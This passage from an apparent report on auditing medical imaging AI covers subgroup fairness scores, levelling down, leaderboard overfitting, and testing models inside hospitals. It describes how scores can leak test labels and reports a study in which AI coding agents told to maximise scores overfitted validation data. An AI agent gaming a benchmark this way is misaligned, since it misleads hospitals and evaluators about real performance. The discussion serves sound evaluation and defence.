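PM's gap of 0.3867 is larger than guessing would usually produce, so some of it may be real. But a real gap is not always a fault. Garrucho and colleagues point out that age and menopausal status can be related to how well chemotherapy works. An algorithm that picked up signs of age on the scan would predict more responders in some age groups than in others, so its sensitivity and false-positive rate would also differ by age. Forcing the rates to be equal could remove information that helps doctors.

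### Levelling down

A team can also close a gap by making the algorithm worse for the group it serves best, which researchers call levelling down. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* describes how to do this by replacing some of the model's predictions with coin tosses. The gap shrinks as the share of coin tosses grows, and it disappears once every prediction is random and the model is useless.

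Under MAMA-MIA's formula, a team could raise its score by making its algorithm worse for one group. Suppose an algorithm identifies 90% of premenopausal complete responders and 60% of postmenopausal ones, with equal numbers in the two groups. Its specificity is 90% in both, and it has no gaps by age or density. Performance is 0.825 and the average gap is 0.10, so the combined score is 0.863. If the team degrades the algorithm until it finds only 60% in both groups, performance falls to 0.75, the gap disappears, and the combined score rises to 0.875. The algorithm then misses four times as many premenopausal complete responders as before, with no improvement for postmenopausal women.

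There is no sign that any team did this deliberately. Garrucho and colleagues warn that it could happen unnoticed, because when software is trained to reduce a gap, lowering performance for the best-served group may be easier than raising it for the worst-served. Something similar has happened in advertising. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta built to comply with a legal settlement on how evenly it shows ads for opportunities. The settlement set no minimum for how many people should see the ads. The system reduced the measured differences between groups, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the ads.

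Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the argument to Derek Parfit and suggests requiring equality only in combination with a baseline for each group. A contest could use a standard program's results in each group as the baseline and reject any entry that did worse in any group. This would suit the outlining task, where the baseline was a working model, but would achieve little for the prediction task, where the baseline was random guessing.

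### A minimum, a worst-group score or better intervals

Garrucho and colleagues now suggest that future contests could score fairness only for entries that meet a minimum level of performance. Even requiring entries to beat the random baseline's 0.5042 would have eliminated pimed-lab and made FME the winner. Requiring a statistically significant improvement on chance would have left only PM. A minimum of 0.70, still modest for a test that guides chemotherapy, would have left no winner, and announcing that would have been more useful to hospitals than naming one.

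An algorithm can meet an overall minimum and still narrow the gap between groups by doing worse for the better-served one. Preventing this requires a minimum for each group, which *OxEnsemble* (2025) describes as often more appropriate in medicine than equal rates. A minimum for each group is also closer to what a hospital wants to know, whether the algorithm is good enough for each kind of patient. But small patient numbers are again a problem. If an algorithm found 10 of 12 complete responders under 40, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity would run from 55% to 95%, so it could pass or fail a minimum of 80% by luck.

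Organisers could instead rank entries by their result in the group where they do worst. A team would then gain nothing by degrading the algorithm for the other groups, and a program that rejected nearly everyone would have a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 in every group, the same as random guessing. But chance distorts this measure too, in the opposite direction. The coin-tossing program has a true sensitivity of 50% in all five age groups, yet the lowest of its five measured sensitivities would average about 38%. The smallest group would often decide the ranking.

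Another option is to correct the measured gap for chance. Lum and colleagues do this for the variance between groups:

corrected variance = Σ(*Y*ₖ − *Ȳ*)² / (*K* − 1) − Σ*SE*ₖ² / *K*

Here *K* is the number of groups, *Y*ₖ is the result in group *k*, *Ȳ* is the average of the group results, and *SE*ₖ is the standard error of *Y*ₖ, or how much it would typically vary by chance. The first part is the observed variation, and the second is the variation expected from chance alone. For the coin-tossing program's sensitivity in the five age groups, both parts average about 0.010, so the corrected figure averages zero. Intervals need a further correction for resampling, and with it 93% to 99.7% of Lum and colleagues' intervals contained the true value.

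The correction removes the bias, but a small group still has too little data to show a gap reliably. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) simulated data with a gap of 0.15 and counted how often a statistical test confirmed it. The test confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs with five people in the group and in about 95% with 120 people. The paper recommends calling a group unresolved if the test cannot confirm a gap, and publishing the group's size and interval so that readers don't mistake the result for evidence that there is no gap.

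Auditors disagree about what to do with groups this small. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) calculates error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. In MAMA-MIA, that rule would exclude women under 40, and probably those in their forties and those over 70, who had just under 30 complete responders each. Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups can marginalise them further. Reporting a small group's result with a wide interval seems better than dropping the group or letting its result decide a ranking. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that resampling gives misleadingly narrow intervals for very small groups, and recommends a Bayesian method when any count is below ten.

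An auditor can also avoid picking out the extremes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group with all the other patients and uses a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. This also shows a hospital which group is doing badly, whereas a fairness score of 0.95 does not reveal whether the women with worse outlines are the youngest, the oldest or those with the densest breasts.

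## Repeated testing and unstable rankings on Kaggle and elsewhere

MAMA-MIA gave each team one try at the final test. Many other leaderboards let a team submit repeatedly and show it a score each time, so the team can overfit to test cases it never sees. In an audit, this overfitting inflates the overall score and also makes subgroup gaps look smaller than they are, because the inflation is often largest for the patients an algorithm serves worst.

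### How scores give away the test labels

A team can overfit a leaderboard without cheating. It submits an algorithm, sees the score, changes something and submits again, keeping the change if the score rises. Some changes raise the score because they improve the algorithm, and others because they happen to suit the test cases. The team cannot tell the two apart, so after many rounds its algorithm contains some changes that will not help new patients.

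A team that tries to extract the labels can do it faster. Suppose a contest has 400 yes-or-no cases, teams submit their answers, and the platform reports exact accuracy. A team that changes its answer to one case can learn the correct answer from whether its score rises or falls by a quarter of a percentage point. About 400 submissions would reveal every label. Requiring teams to submit their algorithms instead of their answers makes this much harder, because a team that can't see the images can't easily choose which answer to change.

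*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs fewer submissions. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each case. The kept sets are each slightly better than chance on those cases, and the vote combines their small advantages. With 100 random submissions on 100 cases, the vote would score about 70% on the leaderboard. On new patients it would score 50%, because the attacker has learned nothing about the disease.

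Kaggle limits the effect of repeated testing by using two leaderboards. Teams submit predictions for every case without knowing which cases count towards the public leaderboard, shown during the contest, and which count towards the private one, which decides the final ranking. In a contest on detecting the Higgs boson, the team at the top of the public leaderboard said it had "played" the board by adjusting its settings semi-automatically. It fell to eighth place on the private data, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020).

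The private part of the test data protects the ranking only while it remains unused. If the organisers keep accepting entries after the contest and show their scores on the private cases, entrants can tune their models to those cases, as they can with the public leaderboard.

### Giving developers less information

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that correcting for many tests on the same held-out data is easy when the developer fixed all the models before testing, but that the correction fails when each new model depends on the results of the last.

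Thresholdout is a program that controls a developer's access to the held-out data. It compares a model's performance on the training data with its performance on the held-out data. If the two are close, the developer learns only that they are close. If they differ, the developer gets the held-out score with random noise added. Most answers therefore reveal very little about the held-out data, so the same data can be used for a very large number of tests as long as the developer's models do not overfit too often.

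Blum and Hardt designed a simpler rule for leaderboards, which they call the Ladder. The organisers choose a margin η and compare each new score with the team's best so far:

publish the new score only if new score > best score + η

If a submission doesn't beat the previous best score by a large enough margin, the Ladder leaderboard repeats the old score. Small lucky gains therefore go unrewarded, and each gain that does count makes the next one harder to get by luck. With *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the error under ordinary scoring can grow as fast as √(*k*/*n*). Under the Ladder it grows no faster than (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises this limit only slightly.

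Organisers may not know what margin to choose, so a second version of the Ladder sets it from the data. A new algorithm must beat the old one by more than one standard error of the difference between their scores. If there are 400 cases and exactly one of the two algorithms is right on 40 of them, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the new algorithm must get at least seven more cases right than the old one.

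Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rescore a Kaggle contest on judging photo quality, with 1,785 usable submissions, and the top ten barely changed. The rule therefore does little harm to honest teams. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the rule that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small, which is when medical contests need the rule most. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of test cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

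An auditor can go further and report only whether a model passed. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give a formula for how far measured accuracy can then be from the truth:

margin = √(ln(2*N*/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *N* is the number of different models the developer could submit across all possible sequences of answers, and δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. For one model, 400 cases and a 5% risk, the margin is 6.8 points. If a developer may submit up to ten versions and stops at the first pass, each later version can only follow failures, so *N* is 10 and the margin is 8.7 points. If the auditor instead reported exact accuracy after each of the ten versions, the margin would be about 27 points. These are worst-case guarantees, and the actual error is usually much smaller, but a hospital loses little by withholding the exact score until the developer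 has finished.

### What 120 Kaggle contests showed

Overfitting has been rarer in practice than the theory allows. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In most contests the two scores rose together, whereas widespread overfitting would have kept public scores rising while private scores stood still.

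The closest analysis covered 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of these, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and the private score was higher about as often as the public one. The top tenth of submissions showed more signs of overfitting, as expected of the entries best adapted to the public cases, but the effect was typically less than one percentage point.

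Five of the 34 contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not divided the cases at random. Another had about 4,000 test recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people. The other three each had a public or private test set of between 90 and 209 cases. Roelofs and colleagues treat all five as outliers and suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against overfitting.

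The outliers are the most relevant part of the study for medical imaging, because the reassuring result comes mostly from contests with test sets that few hospitals could assemble. The median test set in the survey by Reinke and colleagues had 102 cases. Test sets with many images from a few patients are also common, as in the mycetoma contest.

*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that its authors were deeply surprised by how little harm reusing test data had done. It also cites a study of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, in which models ranked in nearly the same order when tested on new pictures. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that a team that keeps a change only when the score is well above its previous best is unknowingly following something like the Ladder.

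### Why medical contests can still have arbitrary winners

Results from eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle, five on diagnosis and three on segmentation, are less reassuring. In five of them, the winner's lead over the entry at the edge of the top 10% was smaller than the typical shift in an entry's score between the public and private test sets. In a sixth, on collapsed lungs, scores fell between the public and private sets by more than the winner's lead, which suggests overfitting. The winner's lead exceeded the typical shift in only two contests, on COVID-19 and on nerve segmentation.

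This does not contradict Roelofs and colleagues, who asked whether public scores are too high on average. Even without overfitting, a contest can have an arbitrary winner if the leading entries differ in performance by less than the test set can detect.

How much scores rise through selection depends mainly on the number of test cases and the number of submissions. Suppose every submission has a true accuracy of 88%, their errors are independent, and a team keeps the one with the highest score. That score will overstate the truth by about this many percentage points:

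| Test cases | Best of 10 submissions | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 9.1 |
| 400 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

On a test set of 10,000 cases, even 1,000 submissions inflate the best score by only about one percentage point, which fits the Kaggle results. On a set of 100 cases, ten submissions inflate it by almost five points. Enlarging the test set therefore reduces this inflation more than tightening the limit on submissions, but a tighter limit costs much less.

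Differences between the public and private test sets can look like overfitting or hide it. If the private cases come from another hospital with blurrier scans, scores will fall even for a team that submitted once. If the private cases are easier, an overfitted algorithm may seem to hold up. An organiser can separate overfitting from differences in the data by checking each team's first submission, made before the team had seen any public score. If the scores of first submissions fall as much as those of final ones, the cause is probably a difference between the test sets.

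### How repeated submission hides a subgroup gap

A hypothetical contest has 400 test cases, 40 of them from a minority group. Every submission has the same true accuracy, 70% for the minority and 90% for everyone else, so overall accuracy is 88% and the gap between the groups is 20 points. A team makes 100 submissions with independent errors and keeps the one with the best overall score.

The number of correct answers in a group of *n* patients with accuracy *p* has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). For the minority this is 40 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 8.4, and for the majority 360 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 32.4. The total is 40.8, so the standard deviation of the overall count is √40.8, or 6.4 cases. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best submission therefore gets about 16 more cases right than its true accuracy predicts, which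 raises its measured overall accuracy by 4 percentage points.

Those 16 lucky cases split between the groups in proportion to their variances. The minority makes up only 10% of the patients but 21% of the variance (8.4/40.8), so it gets about 3.3 of the lucky cases, or 8.2 points on 40 patients. The majority gets the other 12.7, or 3.5 points on 360 patients.

In general, the lift in a group's accuracy is:

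lift = *m* × *p*(1 − *p*) / √*V*

Here *m* is the expected maximum in standard deviations (2.5 for 100 submissions) and *V* is the total variance. Within one contest, *m* and *V* are the same for every group, so groups differ only in *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when accuracy is 50%. The minority gains more because the algorithm is less accurate for it, not because it is small.

Real submissions are far from independent. Blum and Hardt found that the top 50 entries in the photo contest were highly correlated, probably because related algorithms failed on roughly the same cases. If the errors of any two submissions have a correlation of ρ in both groups, selection can exploit only the part that differs, and every lift shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.8, the factor is 0.45:

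| | True accuracy | Best of 100, independent errors | Best of 100, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 90.0% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| Minority | 70.0% | 78.2% | 73.7% |
| Overall | 88.0% | 92.0% | 89.8% |
| Gap | 20.0 points | 15.3 points | 17.9 points |

The figures are averages over many such contests. In a single contest with 40 minority patients, the gap could easily be seven points larger or smaller by chance. More patients would reduce that error. Averaging over many contests would not remove the selection bias, so a review that pooled the published results of 50 contest winners would still underestimate the gap.

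Publishing group scores during the contest could make the problem worse. If the team in this example chose its best submission by the minority's score, that score would rise by about 17 points, to 87%, and the visible gap would shrink to three points. Organisers who want to reveal gaps should record each patient's group but withhold group results until submissions close. Preferably, they should calculate those results on cases that no team has already been scored on.

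### Why choosing by the average can harm a minority

The example assumes that every submission treats the groups alike. In practice, some changes help one group and hurt another, and a team that sees only an average cannot tell. When the minority makes up 10% of the cases, a one-point gain for the majority outweighs any loss of less than nine points for the minority. At 5%, it outweighs any loss of less than 19 points.

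Suppose an algorithm is right for 90% of majority patients and 85% of minority patients, who make up a tenth of the test set. Its overall accuracy is 89.5%. A change raises accuracy to 92% for the majority but lowers it to 70% for the minority. The leaderboard score rises to 89.8%, so the team keeps the change, even though the algorithm now fails twice as many minority patients.

This effect does not depend on luck or a small test set, so the same change would also improve the score on a secret test set of a million patients. As with levelling down, the remedy is a minimum score for each group.

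### How stable rankings are

Changing the test patients can reorder the leaders even if no team overfits. If two algorithms have true accuracies of 90% and 88%, and exactly one of them is right on 10% of cases, the worse one would come out ahead about one time in five on a test set of 102 cases, and the two would tie about one time in ten. Kaggle's medical contests had a median of 1,347 teams in Reinke and colleagues' survey, so dozens of entries will usually be this close together.

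Large test sets don't always produce a reliable ranking either. Blum and Hardt tested the ten leading entries in the photo contest on its 8,400 private cases. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only the eighth and ninth differed significantly from the first. In the Higgs contest, resampling the test data showed that first place was secure, but second and third could have been reversed.

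*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* reviewed 150 challenges and showed that an algorithm's rank often depends on the test data, how the organisers combine the scores, and who drew the reference outlines. A first place that a company advertises may result from the organisers' choice between two versions of the same distance measure.

Research papers outside contests have the same problem. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) estimated the probability that a new method's reported lead over its rivals was due to chance. More than 80% of the papers it examined claimed that their new method did better. That probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the outlining papers. The published results in those papers were too weak to support the claims, though the claims may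 still be true.

A hospital choosing a product should therefore treat a contest's top entries as roughly equal. It could choose among them by how well they perform for the patient groups it serves, since that may differ much more than their average scores do.

### AI agents as contestants

Until recently, the work of building an algorithm limited how many entries anyone could make. AI agents now do much of this work. These language models write code, train models and revise them based on the results. The best-known test of such agents is *MLE-bench* (2024), which uses 75 past Kaggle contests. Because the original test labels are not available, it splits each contest's training data into new training and test sets, as *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) explains. It then compares the agent's score with the human leaderboard.

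Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave a single coding agent 24 hours and one graphics processor for each contest. On 14 selected contests, it scored well enough for a medal in 56% of attempts and beat about two-thirds of the human entries on average.

AI agents made slower progress in medical imaging. *ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, December 2025) tested three agent systems on 20 tasks from ten medical imaging contests. Most of the agents' entries did worse than all the leading human entries they were compared with. On ISIC's skin-cancer contest, which is part of MLE-bench, the best agent reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with a human reference of 0.945. Giving the agents the winners' descriptions of their methods did not close the gap, so the difficulty seemed to lie in the engineering.

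Seven months later, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reported much better results in *Towards Autonomous and Auditable Medical Imaging Model Development*. They ran a team of agents on the same 20 tasks, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. The agents matched or beat the human reference on four tasks, including finding diseased teeth on X-rays and outlining cells. On outlining strokes in MRI scans, they reached a Dice score of 0.71, compared with 0.04 for the best earlier agent and 0.79 for the human reference. The comparison with humans is rough because the human scores come from the contests' secret test sets and the agents' scores come from redivided public data.

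Models built by coding agents have also been entered on live leaderboards. In *Can Coding Agents Build Robust Baselines?*, Moris and Orlando (2026) used a coding agent to build models and submitted them to the official servers of two contests. The models ranked sixth of 15 in both tracks of PUMA, a contest on tissue slides, and 31st of 125 on ISIC's MILK10k among entries that used no outside data. Each model took two to five days. A person reviewed the agent's plans and started the experiments but did not have to correct the modelling code.

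The researchers scored lower on the hidden test than on their own validation data in all three cases, for example 0.62 compared with 0.72 on finding cell nuclei. Choosing among as many as 100 training runs per contest may have inflated the validation scores. But splitting the data by image instead of by patient can alone inflate validation scores, and the researchers had to do this because neither contest supplied patient identifiers.

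### Do agents overfit more than people?

Bertran and colleagues found that AI agents overfitted little in ordinary use, even though an agent can try far more variants than a person. They tested agents based on Claude, a language model from Anthropic, on eight datasets, none of them medical images. The agents improved their models using scores from a validation set, and the researchers checked the results on separate data. The agents did as well or better when they were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

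The researchers also had an agent summarise each winning approach in at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). A new agent given only this summary and the training data could largely reproduce the result. A summary this short cannot hold details of individual test cases, so the success must have come from general choices such as the type of network.

The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them direct access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on separate data. The agents' access to data and their instructions therefore mattered more than whether agents were used. An organiser can limit access by keeping the images and labels on its own servers, but can't control the instructions.

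All the validation sets in these experiments had at least 5,000 cases. With that many cases, 50 submissions and up to seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' formula guarantees that the final measured accuracy is within 4.7 points of the true accuracy. With 102 cases, the median for medical test sets, the same formula gives a margin of 33 points, which is too wide to be useful. Agents may overfit just as little on small medical sets, but no one has shown this.

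Other results suggest that long searches do cause problems. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments in which agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had chosen their final entry by its test score instead of its validation score. It attributes this gap to programming errors that inflate validation scores, and to the use of one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the winner. But part of the gap is due to chance, because picking the entry with the best test score partly means picking the one that was luckiest on the test. A leaderboard that shows agents their test scores would let them benefit from that luck.

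### What mass submission does to a secret test set

If organisers keep publishing scores, they reveal information about the test labels even when the images stay secret. By 2024, the organisers of ARC Prize, a contest in which programs solve visual puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes this as a slow leak and notes that the organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

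A medical contest could reach such numbers quickly. If an agent takes one day to build an entry on one graphics processor, an operator with 100 processors can produce 1,000 entries in ten days. Daily limits for each account will not stop an operator who opens 100 accounts. On a test set of 100 cases, increasing independent submissions from ten to 1,000 roughly doubles the inflation, from 4.8 to 9.1 points. Agents that start from the same language model and toolkits will probably make similar mistakes, so the real increase would be smaller.

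The larger danger is an operator or agent that deliberately combines the scores, as in the majority-vote attack. Ordinary selection yields less and less as submissions increase, but the attack gains with every additional score. Organisers can make it harder by accepting only algorithms, verifying who is behind each account, and publishing rounded scores or using the Ladder. A final set of new patients on which each team gets a single score is safer than any of these measures.

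New patients are scarce in the groups an audit needs. If a contest has 40 test patients from a minority, the organisers cannot replace them every year. They could use patients from larger groups for the live leaderboard and save the minority patients for a final test after submissions close. The live scores would be a poor measure of performance on the minority, but its 40 patients would still be useful for the next audit.

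An auditor who wants to reuse a leaderboard's test cases should ask how many scores the organisers have released, and to whom. Overfitting to the test set affects only models whose developers used those scores, either directly or by building on an entry developed with them. The test set may therefore still give a reliable measure of a product from a company that never took part, even if it no longer does so for the contest's own teams.

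## Testing models inside hospitals

Challenge organisers usually gather the test scans in one place, so they can include only those that hospitals are willing and legally able to hand over. The organisers of the Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge, an offshoot of BraTS, instead left most of their test scans in the hospitals, sent the algorithms there and got back only the scores.

### Brain-tumour algorithms at 32 institutions

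*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports that the FeTS organisers tested 41 models on 2,625 patients at 32 institutions in 2022. Providers in 17 countries contributed data. Eight of the institutions had supplied the central BraTS test set of 570 patients, and the other 24 extended the test to three more continents. The paper's co-authors include staff of hospitals in Nigeria, Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador, so the contest reached regions that hardly appear in most challenge data.

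The top-ranked model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions, whereas human experts average only about 0.83 when compared with one another. The labels may explain part of this difference, because at the remote hospitals, as in BraTS-Africa, experts corrected outlines drafted by nnU-Net and two other algorithms. Seven of the ten highest-ranked models also used nnU-Net at least in part.

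The leading models scored similarly within any one institution, but their scores varied far more between institutions. Zenk and colleagues report weaker results at institutions 10, 11, 16 and 30, mostly for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour. They plot each institution's average and describe the drops as moderate, but some individual outlines failed even at institutions that had supplied training scans. For a hospital choosing among the leading models, checking whether any of them works on its own patients therefore matters more than finding the best one.

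The ranking gave each of its 28 institutions equal weight, so a hospital with 20 of the 2,625 cases counted for about 3.6% of the result. Averaging over patients would have reduced that to less than 1%. Equal weighting keeps large hospitals from dominating the ranking, but a small hospital's scores depend more on chance.

Zenk and colleagues identify the weak institutions only by number, so readers cannot tell whether they serve under-represented populations. The organisers also had little information about patients or scanners, which they say limited their analysis.

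### Faults the organisers could not see from afar

Setting up the software took several weeks. The organisers diagnosed most faults from log files, emails and video calls. Some hospitals' IT departments did not allow Docker, the most common container software, so the organisers converted the entries to another format. Some graphics processors could not run the converted BraTS models. Five institutions ran only some of the models, and the organisers left four institutions out of the ranking. If hospitals with old equipment are most likely to drop out, this kind of test will miss some of the patients an audit most needs to include.

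Errors in the labels were a bigger concern. After the contest, 16 institutions were able to share the reference outlines of 1,201 patients. One organiser checked them by eye and found major errors in 125 cases (10.4%), including empty outlines, duplicate scans and badly aligned images. In 43 cases, annotators had marked blood as enhancing tumour. Removing the faulty cases did not significantly change the results, perhaps because the training labels had similar faults.

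More than 1,400 cases never left their hospitals, and nobody outside has checked them. At the same error rate, about 150 of them would have major faults.

Zenk and colleagues found a way to look for such errors without checking every case. They sorted the cases by how well a strong model agreed with the reference outline, and the lowest fifth contained 54% of the major errors. A hospital could use this method to save its experts' time, but it should also check a random sample of the other cases, because the model's score is very unlikely to fall if labels are corrected only where a model disagrees with them.

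The organisers had the same difficulty explaining failures. They could examine bad outlines only for the scans they held centrally. In those scans, models had mistaken other diseases for swelling around the tumour or missed small, separate pieces of tumour. At the remote hospitals, a low score could result from a poor model, a poor label or an unusual patient. The hospital's radiologists could identify the cause by looking at the scan, so an audit needs their time as well as the hospital's data.

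### How MedPerf works

The FeTS organisers distributed the models with MedPerf, an open platform for testing medical AI without moving the data. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. A committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives, sets the clinical question, the labelling rules and the performance measures. It then recruits hospitals and model owners.

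Each hospital labels its own cases and runs three software containers. The first converts the scans to a common format and checks them for damage. The second runs the model to produce predictions. The third compares the predictions with the labels and writes the scores to a file. The hospital reads the file and decides whether to upload it. The central server stores neither the scans nor the model's code. The hospital's computer needs no network connection while the model runs, which makes it easier to check what data leaves the hospital.

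MedPerf gives hospitals much more control than an ordinary contest does. That control could bias the results, because a hospital can withhold an embarrassing score. Model owners may also have a say in whether others see their results, depending on the committee's rules. For an audit, the committee should get hospitals and model owners to agree to publication before the first run.

MedPerf could also save legal work. Hospitals often need several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement, and Karargyris and colleagues propose standard terms to shorten the negotiations. Early users complained of thin documentation and uninformative error messages, and the developers have since rewritten the documentation. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) notes that MedPerf still relies on each committee to write its own data-preparation code, so a hospital that joins a second test may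 have to prepare its scans again.

### A Canadian hospital group's own test set

A hospital can also test models on its own. In 2022, researchers at Trillium Health Partners, a Canadian hospital group, described a set of 410 chest X-rays for checking AI models before use. They called it a "Challenge Dataset", although it was not part of a contest. They chose the images by hand and deliberately included rare and dangerous findings.

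The researchers tested four models, one from an outside developer and three trained on public data. Sensitivity was 20.7% below the developers' reported figures (interval 13.5% to 29.1%), and specificity was 10.5% below (4.3% to 18.3%). The shortfall reached 43% for critical findings and 46% for unusual ones. An expert who reviewed the errors found that models had missed a pneumomediastinum, a leak of air into the middle of the chest that can be an emergency.

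These figures probably overstate how much worse the models would do in everyday use, because the set contained more difficult cases than a clinic usually sees. The interval for unusual findings runs from 23% to 69%, so the size of that shortfall is very uncertain. A hospital could estimate everyday performance from a random sample, test the models on a separate set of dangerous cases, and report the two results side by side.

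The researchers estimated that they needed about 400 cases, or 1% of the 40,000 that the site handles each year. A small clinic would have to test a larger share of its cases, because the precision of a result depends on the number of cases tested and hardly at all on how many the site handles. A clinic with 4,000 X-rays a year would also need about 400, or 10% of its total.

One researcher owned shares in Pocket Health and Eva Center and had received consulting fees from Canon Medical. The others declared no conflicts. Canada's Digital Technology Supercluster paid for the work, and neither it nor the AI developer took part in the design or analysis.

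### Recent hospital tests, many of them on children

Hospitals that treat children have good reason to run their own tests, since most challenge datasets seem to contain few children. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a 2026 review, gives results for three systems that look for lung nodules on CT scans. FlyerScan is an older type of system, and MONAI is based on deep learning:

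| System | Sensitivity in adults | Sensitivity in children |
|---|---|---|
| FlyerScan | 83.9% | 68.4% |
| MONAI | 95.5% | 53.1% |
| Commercial product, 1 mm slices | 68–100% in earlier studies | 39% |

A leaderboard based on the adult scans would rank MONAI above FlyerScan, so a children's hospital that relied on it would choose the model that performs worse on children. The researchers who compared the two attributed the difference in results to nodule size, which averaged 5.4 mm in the children and 11.0 mm in the adults. Some of the difference might therefore also appear in adults with small nodules.

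A local test can also show which patients and findings a product can be used for. *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, from 2022, tested an adult product on all 2,273 eligible chest X-rays that children had over three months. Sensitivity was 67.2% and specificity was 91.1%. When the researchers excluded children aged two or under and the diagnosis of an enlarged heart, these figures rose to 86.4% and 97.9%. Based on this, a hospital could use the product only for older children and ignore its findings on heart size. It would first need to confirm the result on new patients, because the researchers may have chosen the exclusions after seeing the errors.

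More recent tests have compared results across diseases or between products. *Beyond chronological age*, published in November 2026, found that a commercial bone-age program agreed well with children's radiologists overall, and best for children with orthopaedic problems. A clinic that mainly treats hormonal disorders would therefore need to check the result for those patients before relying on the average. In *A critical comparative study of the performance of three AI-assisted programs*, Pape, Rosolowski and colleagues (2024) ran three bone-age products on the same 306 children in Leipzig. They note that researchers had almost always tested such products separately, which makes the published figures hard to compare.

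### Data that MIDRC withholds

MIDRC, the US repository behind the contest on COVID-19 lung damage, is more centralized. Hospitals send it scans, and it withholds 20% of them for independent tests. Baughan and colleagues explain how it chooses which scans to withhold.

When a new batch arrives, the software first looks for patients who are already in the collection and puts their new scans with their old ones, so that no patient's images end up in both the public part and the withheld part. It sorts the remaining patients into groups with the same hospital, type of scan, COVID-19 status, race, age band, sex and ethnicity. Within each group, it randomly assigns about four-fifths of patients to the public part and one-fifth to the withheld part.

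Baughan and colleagues tried this 2,000 times on 5,000 patients, leaving out the hospital as a factor. The method balanced most characteristics better than a simple random split did, but it was no better for the rarest groups. For example, only three or four of the 17 American Indian or Alaska Native patients would typically end up in the withheld part. The 9,072 possible combinations of characteristics outnumbered the patients, and many combinations had only one patient or none.

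Balance also keeps small groups small in the withheld data. However, MIDRC tests each model on a sample of that data, chosen to suit the model's task and intended patients, so it could include extra people from a small group, up to the number available.

According to Kinahan's *Centralized Imaging Collaborations for AI Readiness*, developers can request a test once they have finished an algorithm for a specific task and population. MIDRC advises on the test, runs the algorithm in a closed system and reports to the developer and the US Food and Drug Administration. The report contains only summary results, so a developer cannot learn which patients the algorithm got wrong. Kinahan describes no role for hospitals in this process, but a hospital could ask a vendor for the report before buying.

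The withheld data are also better protected than MIDRC's contest data. *MIDRC mRALE Mastermind Grand Challenge* explains that the organisers of the contest on COVID-19 lung damage used a separate group of unpublished cases, and that MIDRC withholds such cases only until a contest ends.

Repeated testing can still make the reserve less useful. If MIDRC drew 800 patients at random from a pool of 8,000 for each test, about 80 of the patients in a developer's second test would also have been in the first. MIDRC researchers have developed a way to track this reuse. It will affect small groups first, because if one test uses most of the available patients from a group, the next will have to draw on the same people again.

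### Project AIR and products on the market

Most leaderboard models are research models. The runner-up in the combined FeTS ranking, for example, pooled the outputs of 30 networks. A product has a fixed version, which the vendor can change with an update, and usually a fixed threshold and an official intended use. A contest result is therefore poor evidence about a product, even when both come from the same team.

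Project AIR, in the Netherlands, tested products that estimate bone age from hand X-rays or find lung nodules on chest X-rays. Its researchers tested nine of the 17 eligible products on X-rays of patients from seven Dutch hospitals and published the leaderboards on Grand Challenge.

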